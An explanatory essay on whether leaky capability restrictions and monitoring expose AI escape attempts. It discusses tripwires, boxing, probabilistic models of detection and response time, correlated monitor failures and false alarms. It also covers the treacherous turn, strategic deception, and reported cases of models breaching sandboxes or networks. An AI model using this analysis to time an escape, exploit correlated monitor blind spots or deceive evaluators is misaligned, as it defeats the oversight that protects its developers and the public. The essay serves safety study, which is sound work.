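# Do leaky capability restrictions force an AI's escape attempts into the open?

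## What a capability restriction is and why it might expose an escape

A capability restriction is a limit on what an AI system can do or reach. Developers may run a model without internet access, give it few tools, withhold lasting memory or stop it from learning further. These limits tend to leak, meaning that a capable system has some chance of getting around them or that they weaken over time. One argument in AI safety is that leaky limits are still worth having, because an AI trying to get past one must do something its permitted work does not call for, and people who are watching may catch it.

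Suppose an AI has no internet access and needs a file that exists only on the internet. If it keeps within its limits, it has to give up or report that it is stuck. To get the file any other way, it has to act outside the task its developers set. An AI with open access would fetch the same file and leave nothing unusual in the logs, so fetching the file is revealing only because of the restriction. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar case. A research model inside OpenAI was running in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems, and it tried to reach the internet after the sandbox's connection had failed.

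An escape attempt is an AI's effort to act outside the limits its developers set, whatever its motive. A model with a broken connection may only be trying to finish its work, but the argument matters most for an AI that has its own reasons to escape. An overt step is an action that can reveal the attempt. The AI needs it to get around the limit but not to do the permitted task, and it leaves a trace someone could notice. Monitoring is any process, human or automated, that inspects an AI's actions, outputs or reasoning for signs of trouble.

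### What a misaligned, power-seeking AI would be

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because its objective was fine. Misaligned behaviour looks competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

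Plenty of misaligned behaviour does not involve escape. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to town A and none to town B. This could do serious harm, but the system is not trying to gain resources or control. It would become power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith expects misaligned behaviour to become power-seeking often, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. A system that plans strategically in pursuit of a faulty objective therefore has a default reason to acquire them. This hypothesis is usually called instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith lists breaking out of a contained environment among its possible results.

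Carlsmith had little evidence for instrumental convergence in 2021. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide and seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, but they learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps. Carlsmith grants that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much the AIs planned. He also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false, for instance if training gives a system habits that keep it from even considering such plans.

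### Objectives, capabilities and circumstances

Carlsmith divides preventing power-seeking into two tasks. Designers have to build a system whose objectives cause no trouble on some set of inputs, and then they and others have to make sure the system receives only those inputs. Restrictions would be unnecessary if the safe set included every input, and the smaller the set is, the more safety depends on them. He identifies three things one can try to control.

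One is the system's objectives, which most alignment research has focused on. Training can go wrong here because developers usually train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In one case Carlsmith cites, developers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

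Carlsmith argues that a less capable AI is easier for people to predict and correct, and that it will find it harder to gain, keep or use power. This gives it a stronger incentive to cooperate and to make do with what humans provide. He favours specialisation for this reason. An AI skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than a more general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. A narrow system can still do great damage, though, if its one skill is hacking.

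Carlsmith uses "circumstances" to mean the options and incentives a system faces. For example, running it on a computer without internet access removes an option, and the prospect of getting caught changes an incentive. He would therefore class a lack of internet access as a matter of circumstances rather than capability, but the distinction matters little here, and "capability restriction" covers both. His *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) compares fixed barriers to the bars of a prison cell and oversight to the guards. The argument about exposure needs both, because barriers make a system that tries to escape do something unusual, and oversight is needed to notice it.

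The 2021 report illustrates this with a contractor named Bob, who works for pay and has no access to the company bank account. If Bob were better at hacking, efforts to keep him out of the account might fail without his employer knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, he would have less reason not to steal. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to keep pace with the most capable AI systems, though he allows that other, more trustworthy AIs could help.

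### Why limits leak

Some leaks are software defects. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched the public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had a critical flaw disclosed within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products would contain a smarter-than-human system.

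Other limits work at first but weaken over time. Developers add tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it keep notes, call other programs and work through long tasks. Carlsmith points out that well-coordinated specialised systems can end up acting as one quite general agent. A limit on each system may therefore not limit the whole. Learning also weakens limits. A system with fixed internal settings is easier to keep within bounds, but customers may want one that remembers past events and improves on the job. Its developers then have to predict what it will learn. Self-improvement is the extreme case. Babcock and colleagues describe an AI that is as good at AI research as its makers and could use each gain in ability to find the next. They single out an AI's ability to modify itself as something to watch closely.

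Developers also have financial reasons to avoid capability restrictions. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to scale up the most capable systems, which would make obsolete any safety strategy that depends on keeping them weak. Withholding internet access is a current example of a restriction that a developer can maintain, though doing so is expensive. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, OpenAI declared in October 2026 that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without internet access, and it built an "offline world" of stored web pages for them. The rival developer Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully offline, and isolating the training infrastructure would be awkward and expensive.

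### Bostrom's four methods and the tripwire

The idea of catching an AI at the boundary predates these systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under capability control methods. The EA Forum defines these as methods that try to prevent bad outcomes by restricting what an AI can do, in contrast to motivation selection, which tries to shape what it wants to do. Bostrom's four methods are boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires.

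Boxing limits the AI's contact with the world. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) distinguishes physical containment from informational containment. At its most extreme, informational containment would only let the AI answer yes or no through a text terminal. Bostrom doubts that any box can be perfect, because a useful AI has to interact with people, who can be manipulated.

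Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it benefits from behaving well. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the AI values secret number sequences, which its keepers hand over one at a time. Each sequence is worth 99 percent of all the remaining value. If misbehaving always carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next sequence, and cooperating brings that risk below 1 percent, the AI should cooperate. The scheme depends on the AI believing that someone would catch it. Where the scheme works, it deters escape attempts, so there are none to observe.

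Stunting an AI means giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Danaher reports that Bostrom sees a dilemma in this, because an AI that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one that is stunted too little overcomes its handicaps. A stunted AI that is still useful is therefore likely to have a leaky restriction.

A tripwire is a mechanism that raises an alarm or shuts a system down when the system crosses a set limit. LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry uses the word only for devices that detect signs of misalignment and shut the AI down automatically. Bostrom describes three kinds. Ability tripwires go off when tests show that the AI has become too capable or is improving too fast, and content tripwires go off when its internal processing changes suspiciously. Behavioural tripwires detect any attempt by a boxed AI to breach its box. They already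 contain the exposure argument in outline, because they put alarms on the ways through a barrier that need not be perfect. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 13*, also mention the "honey pot", a bait that leads an undesirable AI to reveal itself by its actions.

Current policy writing often uses "tripwire" in another sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, uses the term in describing if-then commitments, which are promises to act once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. This kind of tripwire is close to Bostrom's ability tripwire, and a model can set it off without trying to escape.

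Bostrom thought tripwires useful during development and in combination with other methods. He also expected that an advanced AI might subvert them, and that developers might lose patience with alarms that repeatedly delayed their work. Babcock and colleagues propose a partial defense against subversion, a container with internal security boundaries that could keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning which ones exist. They regard containment as a tool for testing AIs while researchers look for something more robust, and Grace's notes likewise suggest that boxing, stunting and tripwires are mostly stalling measures. If so, these methods are valuable largely for what developers learn while the limits hold, and a caught escape attempt would be among the most informative things they could observe.

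### The argument in five links

Set out in full, the argument has five links:

1. The limit blocks something the AI wants.
2. Getting round the limit needs an overt step.
3. Someone notices the step.
4. The response comes in time.
5. The AI tries now instead of waiting.

All of them have to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, they would all hold about one time in three.

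"Wants" can be meant loosely here. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, an AI agent wants nothing and merely optimises, so it will go through your network if that is the shortest way to its objective. OpenAI gave a similar account of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve cybersecurity tests. An AI that is reward hacking can therefore run into a limit just as a power-seeking one can, but a limit on something the AI has no use for will expose nothing.

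An AI can escape without an overt step if its permitted work already includes everything the escape requires. For example, an AI whose task is to talk with a human gatekeeper could use that conversation to persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. Narrower tasks make an overt step more likely to be necessary, because they include less of what an escape requires.

A trace is also no use if nobody can understand it. Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty with advanced systems, which might pursue strategies that humans cannot recognise as a problem while they are under way. Even with weaker systems, reviewers cannot check everything. Suppose they check one action in a thousand at random. If an escape takes five actions, they will miss all five 99.5 percent of the time. If it takes a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of checking at least one. A barrier that only makes the escape longer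 can therefore still help reviewers detect it, as long as they recognise a bad action when they see one.

They also need timely detection, which means detection early enough for the response to finish before the attempt succeeds. An AI is caught in the act if someone detects it during the attempt, with clear enough evidence and enough time to act. Carlsmith warns that an AI might crowd its bad actions into a period too short for anyone to respond. Late detection is sometimes survivable. For example, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, according to the Hindustan Times. Late detection would not be survivable after a decisive escape, which leaves humans unable to correct or stop the system.

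A restriction doesn't itself make an AI try to escape early. The AI could instead behave well while it is weak and turn on its developers once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, would help such an AI choose when to act. Developers would then get no warning shot (a visible but survivable case of an AI seeking power or breaking limits against their intentions). Carlsmith's own case for keeping systems weak also suggests that an AI might wait. If a weak AI has more to gain from cooperating than from a grab for power that would probably fail, the restriction that would expose an escape attempt also gives the AI a reason to delay it.

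## How a leaky limit makes escape visible, and how much that is worth

Only some limits produce a noticeable event when an AI gets round them. The value of that event depends on the monitoring and on how quickly people respond, and the worked examples below use simple arithmetic to show how much. Their numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured them for a real system. The examples also assume that the AI tries to escape now, so they don't cover the separate problem of an AI that waits for a better moment.

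### Which limits leave an event to notice

Access limits are the easiest to monitor. If a developer withholds an internet connection, a password or a set of files, an AI that crosses that limit does so at a specific time and place, and the developer can put an alarm there. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common way to do this for AI agents, which act through software tools. Fixed rules search each proposed action for suspicious patterns before it runs, one or more AI judges read it and give a verdict, and sometimes a person reviews it too.

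When an agent browses the web all day as part of its job, one more connection is little evidence that it is trying to escape. Its developers can make an attempt easier to spot with a narrower limit, such as a list of approved sites, because a connection to any other site then stands out.

An AI that is short of money, memory or computing power has to accumulate it, so there may be no single moment when it crosses a line. But accumulation takes time, and large amounts are hard to hide. Carlsmith notes that research, technology development and manufacturing can need a lot of noticeable infrastructure, and that if training a system took enormous resources, improving it could take even more. He also acknowledges that an AI might operate behind a shell company or impersonate people, so whether anyone notices depends a lot on how well it can hide and for how long.

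Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, makes a similar point about an AI that is still in its box. If the AI is not yet superintelligent and wants to improve itself secretly, it needs a method that it is clever enough to invent and that outsiders won't see. Turchin thinks these two requirements conflict. For example, an AI that built a model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power. Developers could spot this more easily if the AI already filled its computer's memory.

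Turchin also suggests making the AI's program very large compared with the internet connections and portable drives of the day, so that people could see it leaving. He put GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at roughly 175 gigabytes, small enough to send over a phone connection. At one gigabit per second, a file of that size takes about 23 minutes to transfer, while a one-petabyte program would take about three months. This protection shrinks as connections get faster. Turchin says the AI might also compress itself, although he thinks that would take time and could be visible from outside.

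A developer who sets resource limits has to decide how much use is too much. A sudden doubling of memory use is obvious, but a slow rise may look the same as one caused by a growing number of customers.

An AI can outgrow a limit on its skill or knowledge without crossing any boundary. Babcock and colleagues suggest withholding books on psychology, negotiation and computer security from a contained AI, but they note that it might still learn psychology from literature or work out its surroundings by experiment. If reading novels is part of its permitted task, there is no violation to report. Turchin describes a case in which an AI gains ability very quickly from something like a better rule of behaviour or a new way of analysing data, with no change to its code or hardware. Tests may detect the new ability, but there is no escape attempt to catch until the AI uses it. A limit on skill therefore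 mostly delays the AI. Once the AI has outgrown it, developers depend on their access and resource limits to expose escape attempts.

Developers may also lift any of these limits themselves. If a company connects its model to the internet because customers ask for it, the monitors have nothing to flag, since the model is now acting within its permissions. An AI with aims of its own could benefit from this without ever trying to escape. Carlsmith argues that such a system would have an incentive to be useful and well behaved during testing, because that persuades people to deploy it. A company could record who loosened which limit and why, but this would be a check on its staff and would reveal little about the AI.

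### A race between escape and capture

Take an AI behind an access limit that it can try to get past again and again. On each attempt it has a probability *s* of getting out unseen, and its developers have a probability *d* of catching and stopping it. If neither happens, the attempt fails without anyone noticing, and the AI can try again. The chance that it escapes before anyone captures it is the sum of its chances on the first attempt, the second and so on:

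*s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Attempts that fail unnoticed don't change the AI's chance of escaping before it is caught, because they only delay the outcome. If *s* is 1 percent and *d* is 9 percent, the AI escapes 10 percent of the time, and it takes ten attempts on average for it to escape or be caught. If staff ignore half of the alarms, *d* falls to 4.5 percent and the AI escapes about 18 percent of the time. If they ignore nine alarms in ten, it escapes 53 percent of the time. Without any monitoring, *d* is zero, and an AI with unlimited attempts is practically certain to escape. Even if *s* stayed at 1 percent, it would have a 63 percent chance of escaping within 100 attempts and a 99 percent chance within 500.

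The chance of escape here depends only on the ratio of *s* to *d*, so doubling *d* to 18 percent has the same effect as halving *s* to 0.5 percent. Either change lowers the chance to about 5 percent. The strongest argument for a leaky limit is that a developer who cannot build a tighter sandbox may be able to get the same protection from better monitoring.

The result depends on the AI needing many attempts. If it makes only one, it escapes with probability *s*, which is 1 percent in this example regardless of *d*. Monitoring can still lower *s* by catching attempts that would otherwise have worked, but the developers lose the many failed attempts during which they might have caught the AI.

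The formula also holds only if *s* and *d* stay constant, but an AI may learn from its failures. Suppose every unnoticed failure adds one percentage point to *s* while *d* stays at 9 percent. The chance of escape then rises from 10 percent to about 38 percent. Babcock and colleagues recommend intrusion detection partly for this reason. They argue that it penalizes failed attempts and stops an AI from keeping its progress towards breaking out.

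Finally, catching the AI has to end the race. If developers catch it and restart the same system with the same odds, it gets another chance. Over seven such races, each with a 10 percent chance of escape, the AI has a 52 percent chance of escaping at least once. Turchin likewise says that the overall risk depends on how many contained AIs there are and how often people use them. In his example, people consult an AI 1,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error each time, which leaves about a 90 percent chance of no such error. He would therefore save the most general systems for a small number of important questions.

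### What further barriers add

An escape may take several steps, and each one gives the monitors another chance to notice it. Suppose there are five steps and the monitors notice each one independently with probability 0.3. The AI then completes all five unseen with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The monitors would notice about 83 percent of such escapes, even though they miss most individual steps.

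This assumes that the five chances are independent. But a single monitor might cover all five steps and either work or fail for the whole escape. It might fail because somebody switched it off, for example, or because it cannot recognise this sort of behaviour. If it misses the AI's first step, it will also miss the other four, so the AI passes unseen 70 percent of the time. Most real systems presumably fall somewhere between 17 and 70 percent.

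*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an idealised example in which each protection fails one time in ten, but the chance that they all fail together is only one in ten billion. Ten protections give that figure if their failures are independent, because the probabilities then multiply. The paper examines whether AI safety techniques in fact share ways of failing.

Yang tested the assumption on the checks that companies use for AI agents. The test used 1,119 example actions, and a check should have blocked 560 of them. Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of those 560. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1 percent would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent (29 actions) did. A non-AI layer of fixed rules missed 13.4 percent by itself. Combined with one of these judges, it missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors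 were independent.

Yang uses these results to calculate how many independent layers would perform as well as each combination of checks. The figures use a stricter count, which doesn't treat an action as stopped if a check refers it to a human. Any two judges are equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1. A developer who already has an AI judge would therefore probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second judge.

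How well a check performed by itself was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but it didn't catch any more of the bad actions that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the bad actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

The five-step example checks one action after another, but Yang's experiment put several checks on a single action and had no adversary adapting to them. Yang warns that a score near two layers should not reassure anyone facing an attacker who targets the actions that all the checks miss. On one outside set of examples, where every layer missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judge were only about midway between failing together and failing independently. It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any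 judge, and Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32 to 62 percent.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which looks at AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. It also reports that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A developer that uses one of its models to monitor another could therefore have fewer independent checks than it thinks, and the problem might get worse with each generation of models.

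### Whether the response comes in time

Detection is timely only if detecting the attempt and responding to it together take less time than the AI still needs to escape. People who protect nuclear material and buildings plan around the same condition.

Suppose the same five steps take the AI two hours each, and each still has an independent 30 percent chance of being noticed. Any alarm goes off at the end of a step. An alarm after step five is too late because the AI is already out, and how many of the earlier alarms help depends on how long the response takes.

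| Time needed to respond | Last step at which an alarm helps | Chance of a useful alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Step 4 | 76% |
| 3 hours | Step 3 | 66% |
| 5 hours | Step 2 | 51% |
| 7 hours | Step 1 | 30% |
| 9 hours | None | 0% |

A team that needed nine hours to respond, perhaps because nobody reads alerts overnight, would notice 83 percent of the escapes and stop none of them. Responding faster is therefore worthwhile even if the monitors don't improve. An obstacle that comes after the first alarm gives people more time to respond, while one that comes before it may tire or deter the AI but doesn't give them more time.

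These figures assume that every step takes a known, fixed time. If the times vary, a response that is fast enough on average can still come too late. Suppose the response takes five hours and the AI still needs six hours on average. If the AI needs one hour half of the time and eleven hours the other half, the response comes too late in half of all cases.

If the AI takes all its steps within a few minutes, as Carlsmith fears it might, people will be too slow to stop it and the shutdown has to be automatic. Turchin considers a more extreme case, based on an idea from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so for a short time the decision might be visible to anyone who could read its reasoning. Turchin thinks this period could be as short as a millisecond, depending on how developers build the AI and its control system. He would like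 them to choose designs that make the period as long as possible and the reasoning readable to outsiders, but he noted in 2021 that most neural networks were opaque.

### False alarms

When escape attempts are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is good, which makes an automatic shutdown harder to accept. Suppose a developer runs a model a million times and ten of those runs contain a real attempt. The monitor detects 90 percent of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other runs. This produces nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alarms are real.

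Catching more of the attempts hardly changes this. If the monitor caught all ten, about 1 percent of the alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to around one in 110,000.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for ordinary computer security. He imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, and Axelsson believed that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He hadn't measured how security staff behave, and he called for work on how many false alarms they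 would tolerate. If he was right, false alarms lead staff to ignore alarms, which lowers *d* in the race between escape and capture.

The calculation assumes that real attempts are very rare. With 1,000 real attempts in the million runs, the same monitor would raise 900 real alerts and 999 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. False alarms are therefore the biggest nuisance for a developer whose model hardly ever misbehaves, and who also has the most reason to think the monitoring is a waste of money.

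A second check can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. Suppose that someone reviews the roughly 1,009 alerts in the first example and keeps 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones. About eight real alerts and ten false ones remain, so 45 percent are now real. However, the overall detection rate falls from 90 to 81 percent. This calculation again assumes independence. If innocent runs that look suspicious to the monitor also look suspicious to the reviewer, far more than ten false alerts will remain.

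Reviews take time as well. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in computer security: acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. If an AI is partway through an escape, any wait reduces the time people have left to stop it. A developer might pause the run during the review, which would cost much less than a permanent shutdown if the alarm proved false.

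### Three designs that use the idea

Turchin's multilevel boxing is modelled on the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Operators want a steady chain reaction, and detectors monitor neutron levels so that emergency rods can drop in before the reaction runs away. If that fails, there are further safety systems, a concrete containment building and an exclusion zone. Turchin proposes four corresponding levels for AI. The first is a design that is as safe as possible in itself. The second limits self-improvement and adds "circuit breakers" that stop the system when something suspicious happens. The third is the box that isolates the AI from the outside world, and the fourth consists of ways to fight an AI that has already escaped.

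The second level is the most relevant to exposure. Turchin would trigger a shutdown if the AI's memory or energy use grew unexpectedly, if its goals changed, or if it tried to read or alter its own code. He would also set out decoys, such as a fake copy of the source code or an apparent offer of extra memory, which an AI with no interest in gaining power would leave alone. He has less faith in the box itself, which he gives about a 10 percent chance of stopping a hostile AI. He thinks that if developers need the box, they have most likely already failed.

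The main weakness is that the levels may not fail independently. Turchin counts around 30 measures and supposes that each fails 90 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, they all fail together only 4.2 percent of the time. But if the measures fell into ten groups that each failed as a unit, the figure would be 35 percent. Turchin mentions that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to multiplying probabilities like this. One possible reason is that an agent capable enough to defeat one measure may be able to defeat them all, or may find a route around them. Turchin accepts that the system would not hold a superintelligence, and expects that any containment would eventually break with millions of AIs running for many years.

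Babcock and colleagues would protect their tripwires from the AI by layering several dissimilar kinds of containment, so that the AI could start probing an outer layer only after breaking all the inner ones. The tripwires would ideally sit in the outer layers. Some would be technical and detect events such as code running where it shouldn't, while others, which they call semantic, would check the content of the AI's plans for signs of deception. They wanted the semantic tripwires to be outside the memory that the AI can read, but in 2017 they thought it was too early to design them because nobody knew what algorithms advanced AI would use.

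The main weakness of this design is that it protects the tripwires from the AI but not from the developers. Babcock and colleagues, like Bostrom, warn that people might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to be giving false alarms, with disastrous results. Judging by Axelsson's arithmetic, people would often be tempted to do this. Keeping the tripwires secret may also be difficult. Babcock and colleagues argue for hiding information from an AI on the grounds that researchers control everything it learns. Researchers have less control over what a model learns when it trains on a large part of the public web, where it can read about tripwires in general even if the details of its own remain secret.

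Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, suggests a tripwire that the AI would want to set off. The AI's main goal would be to get itself switched off, and if it failed at that, its next goal would be to help people. An AI of ordinary ability would be unable to reach the off switch, so it would help people instead. Conitzer credits the idea of an AI that seeks its own shutdown to earlier authors, including Goldstein and Robinson.

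The AI would sit inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple, fast and reliable off switch between them. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they could and the inner one weaker, so that any AI capable enough to worry them could leave it, reach the switch and turn itself off. For example, they could set up a public website and tell the AI that visiting it once leads to shutdown. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then get what it wanted at once, and would have no reason to use that access for anything else.

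Conitzer would add other exits for other dangerous abilities. If developers were worried that the AI might learn to manipulate people, they could include puzzles about what other people think and want, and make a correct solution open the inner sandbox. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating someone. Opening the sandbox this way would give developers a visible sign of a growing skill that normally goes unnoticed. The AI would have no motive to hide it, as long as it had the goal its developers intended.

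Conitzer sketches an informal proof that developers who follow the scheme would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some lesser combination is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers will build and fully evaluate an AI at that intermediate level before they try a more powerful one.
- That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the switch.
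- The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is that before any dangerous AI there would have been a weaker one that switched itself off, and the developers would have stopped there. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof.

The third assumption looks like the weakest, because the design depends on the AI actually having the goal of shutting down. Training might produce an AI that behaves correctly in every evaluation but differently elsewhere. Conitzer also gives a more ordinary example, in which a language model told earlier to complete all its objectives puts off the shutdown until it has finished its other work. An AI that didn't want to press the switch could easily leave the inner sandbox, and only the outer one would be left to contain it.

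The other assumptions are doubtful too. An AI might become able to manipulate people through its ordinary text channel before it could solve any of the puzzles, which would mean the developers had unknowingly made the inner sandbox too strong. Abilities might also jump so far from one model to the next that no intermediate AI existed. And an AI that keeps switching itself off is not much use to a company that needs its work. Conitzer worries that people would keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI went back to work, even after its abilities had become dangerous.

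## The objection that a decisive escape comes without warning

The main objection to the argument is that a capable AI would wait until a single escape attempt was likely to be decisive, rather than trying now as the worked examples assumed. Better monitoring would then give it more reason to wait, and its developers might see nothing unusual until it was too late to act.

### The treacherous turn

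In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom explains the idea with an imagined history. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on innocent people, but accidents become rarer as the software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and they have good data to support this. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, where its behavior improves as they make it more capable. They let it out, and it turns on them. The trend was real, but it reversed once the AI was strong enough not to need anyone's approval.

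Bostrom is responding to the proposal to test an AI thoroughly in a closed environment before releasing it. John Danaher calls this the safety test objection on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and quotes Bostrom's reply. A friendly AI and an unfriendly one both have reason to behave well during testing, since that is how either of them gets released. Testers therefore can't tell from good behaviour which one they have.

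*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to *King Lear*. Before dividing his kingdom, the king asks his three daughters to say how much they love him. The elder two make extravagant speeches, while the youngest refuses to compete. Lear's test rewards whoever will say what he wants to hear, and he finds out what his elder daughters are like only after giving them the kingdom.

Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls the deliberate version of the treacherous turn "strategic betrayal". The AI pretends to share its developers' aims because they would otherwise shut it down, modify it or keep it away from important work. It drops the pretence once it has enough power. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how training might produce such a system. A trained model may plan towards an objective of its own, which may differ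 from the one its developers rewarded. If it does its job well only to further its own objective, it will probably stop as soon as it no longer needs to.

A treacherous turn can also happen without a long deception. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, a weak agent may cooperate because trade gets it more than force would, and then stop cooperating once it can take what it wants. Until then, it may have no secret plan for a monitor to find.

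In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it can't yet get away with this, it hides the idea until it can. Even a complete record of its reasoning before then would contain no sign of the plan, because the AI hadn't yet thought of it.

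### A first try that has to work

Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot rely on this with a sufficiently dangerous AI, because if it is misaligned it will kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the mistake. Their methods therefore have to work on what he calls the first critical try. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and he thinks people with unlimited attempts would eventually find out which of their ideas work. Developers can also learn from weaker systems, but they then have to apply those lessons to a system with options that the weaker ones lacked.

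A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes this as a gap between Before, when people can observe failures and learn from them, and After, when a failure kills the observer. Every escape attempt that developers catch and survive happens Before, so it helps them prevent a decisive escape only if what they learn from it is still true After.

Carlsmith quotes the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. According to the comment on Before and After, a smooth move from one to the other still requires generalising across the gap. Both claims could be true. Slow progress would give developers more failures to study, but the last of these might still differ in important ways from the first failure they can't survive.

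Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI changing its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If about half of alignment problems naturally arise after this one, they will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. Researchers can try to provoke these later problems early, under safe conditions, but they have to guess correctly what the problems will be.

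In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their general-audience book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that superintelligences don't give warning shots, because they don't make clumsy mistakes that leave people time to shut them down. They think a disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might blame the user and ask to build better defensive AI more quickly. The warnings also may not grow in proportion to the danger, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

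Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to work out the probable cause, and six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This problem would remain even with plenty of warnings, because developers would still not understand what had gone wrong.

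### Why warnings may become rarer

Carlsmith is less certain that the first serious failure will be fatal. If misalignment is a problem, he thinks it plausible that people will notice and correct power-seeking in relatively weak systems. He would like this to happen early, when failures are easier to control and researchers have time to study them. But he expects fewer warnings as systems become more capable, whether or not developers get better at aligning them, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will notice and stop. Developers might see fewer incidents and conclude that they had solved the problem, or that earlier models misbehaved only because they weren't intelligent enough.

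In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or might not happen. An AI has to understand how power would help it before it seeks power, and what will happen if someone catches it before it hides its intentions. These may be closely related kinds of understanding. If they appear six months apart, developers have six months of clumsy attempts to learn from. If the same new model has both, there are no clumsy attempts, even if AI progress overall has been gradual.

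The footnote only raises a possibility, and Carlsmith doesn't estimate how long the period would last. Elsewhere in the report he compares the deceptions of rudimentary AI systems to children's lies, which adults can easily spot. Children spend years telling such lies before they get good at lying. It is unclear whether AI systems will go through a similar stage, and a developer who releases a much more capable model every few months might miss it.

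### When it pays to wait

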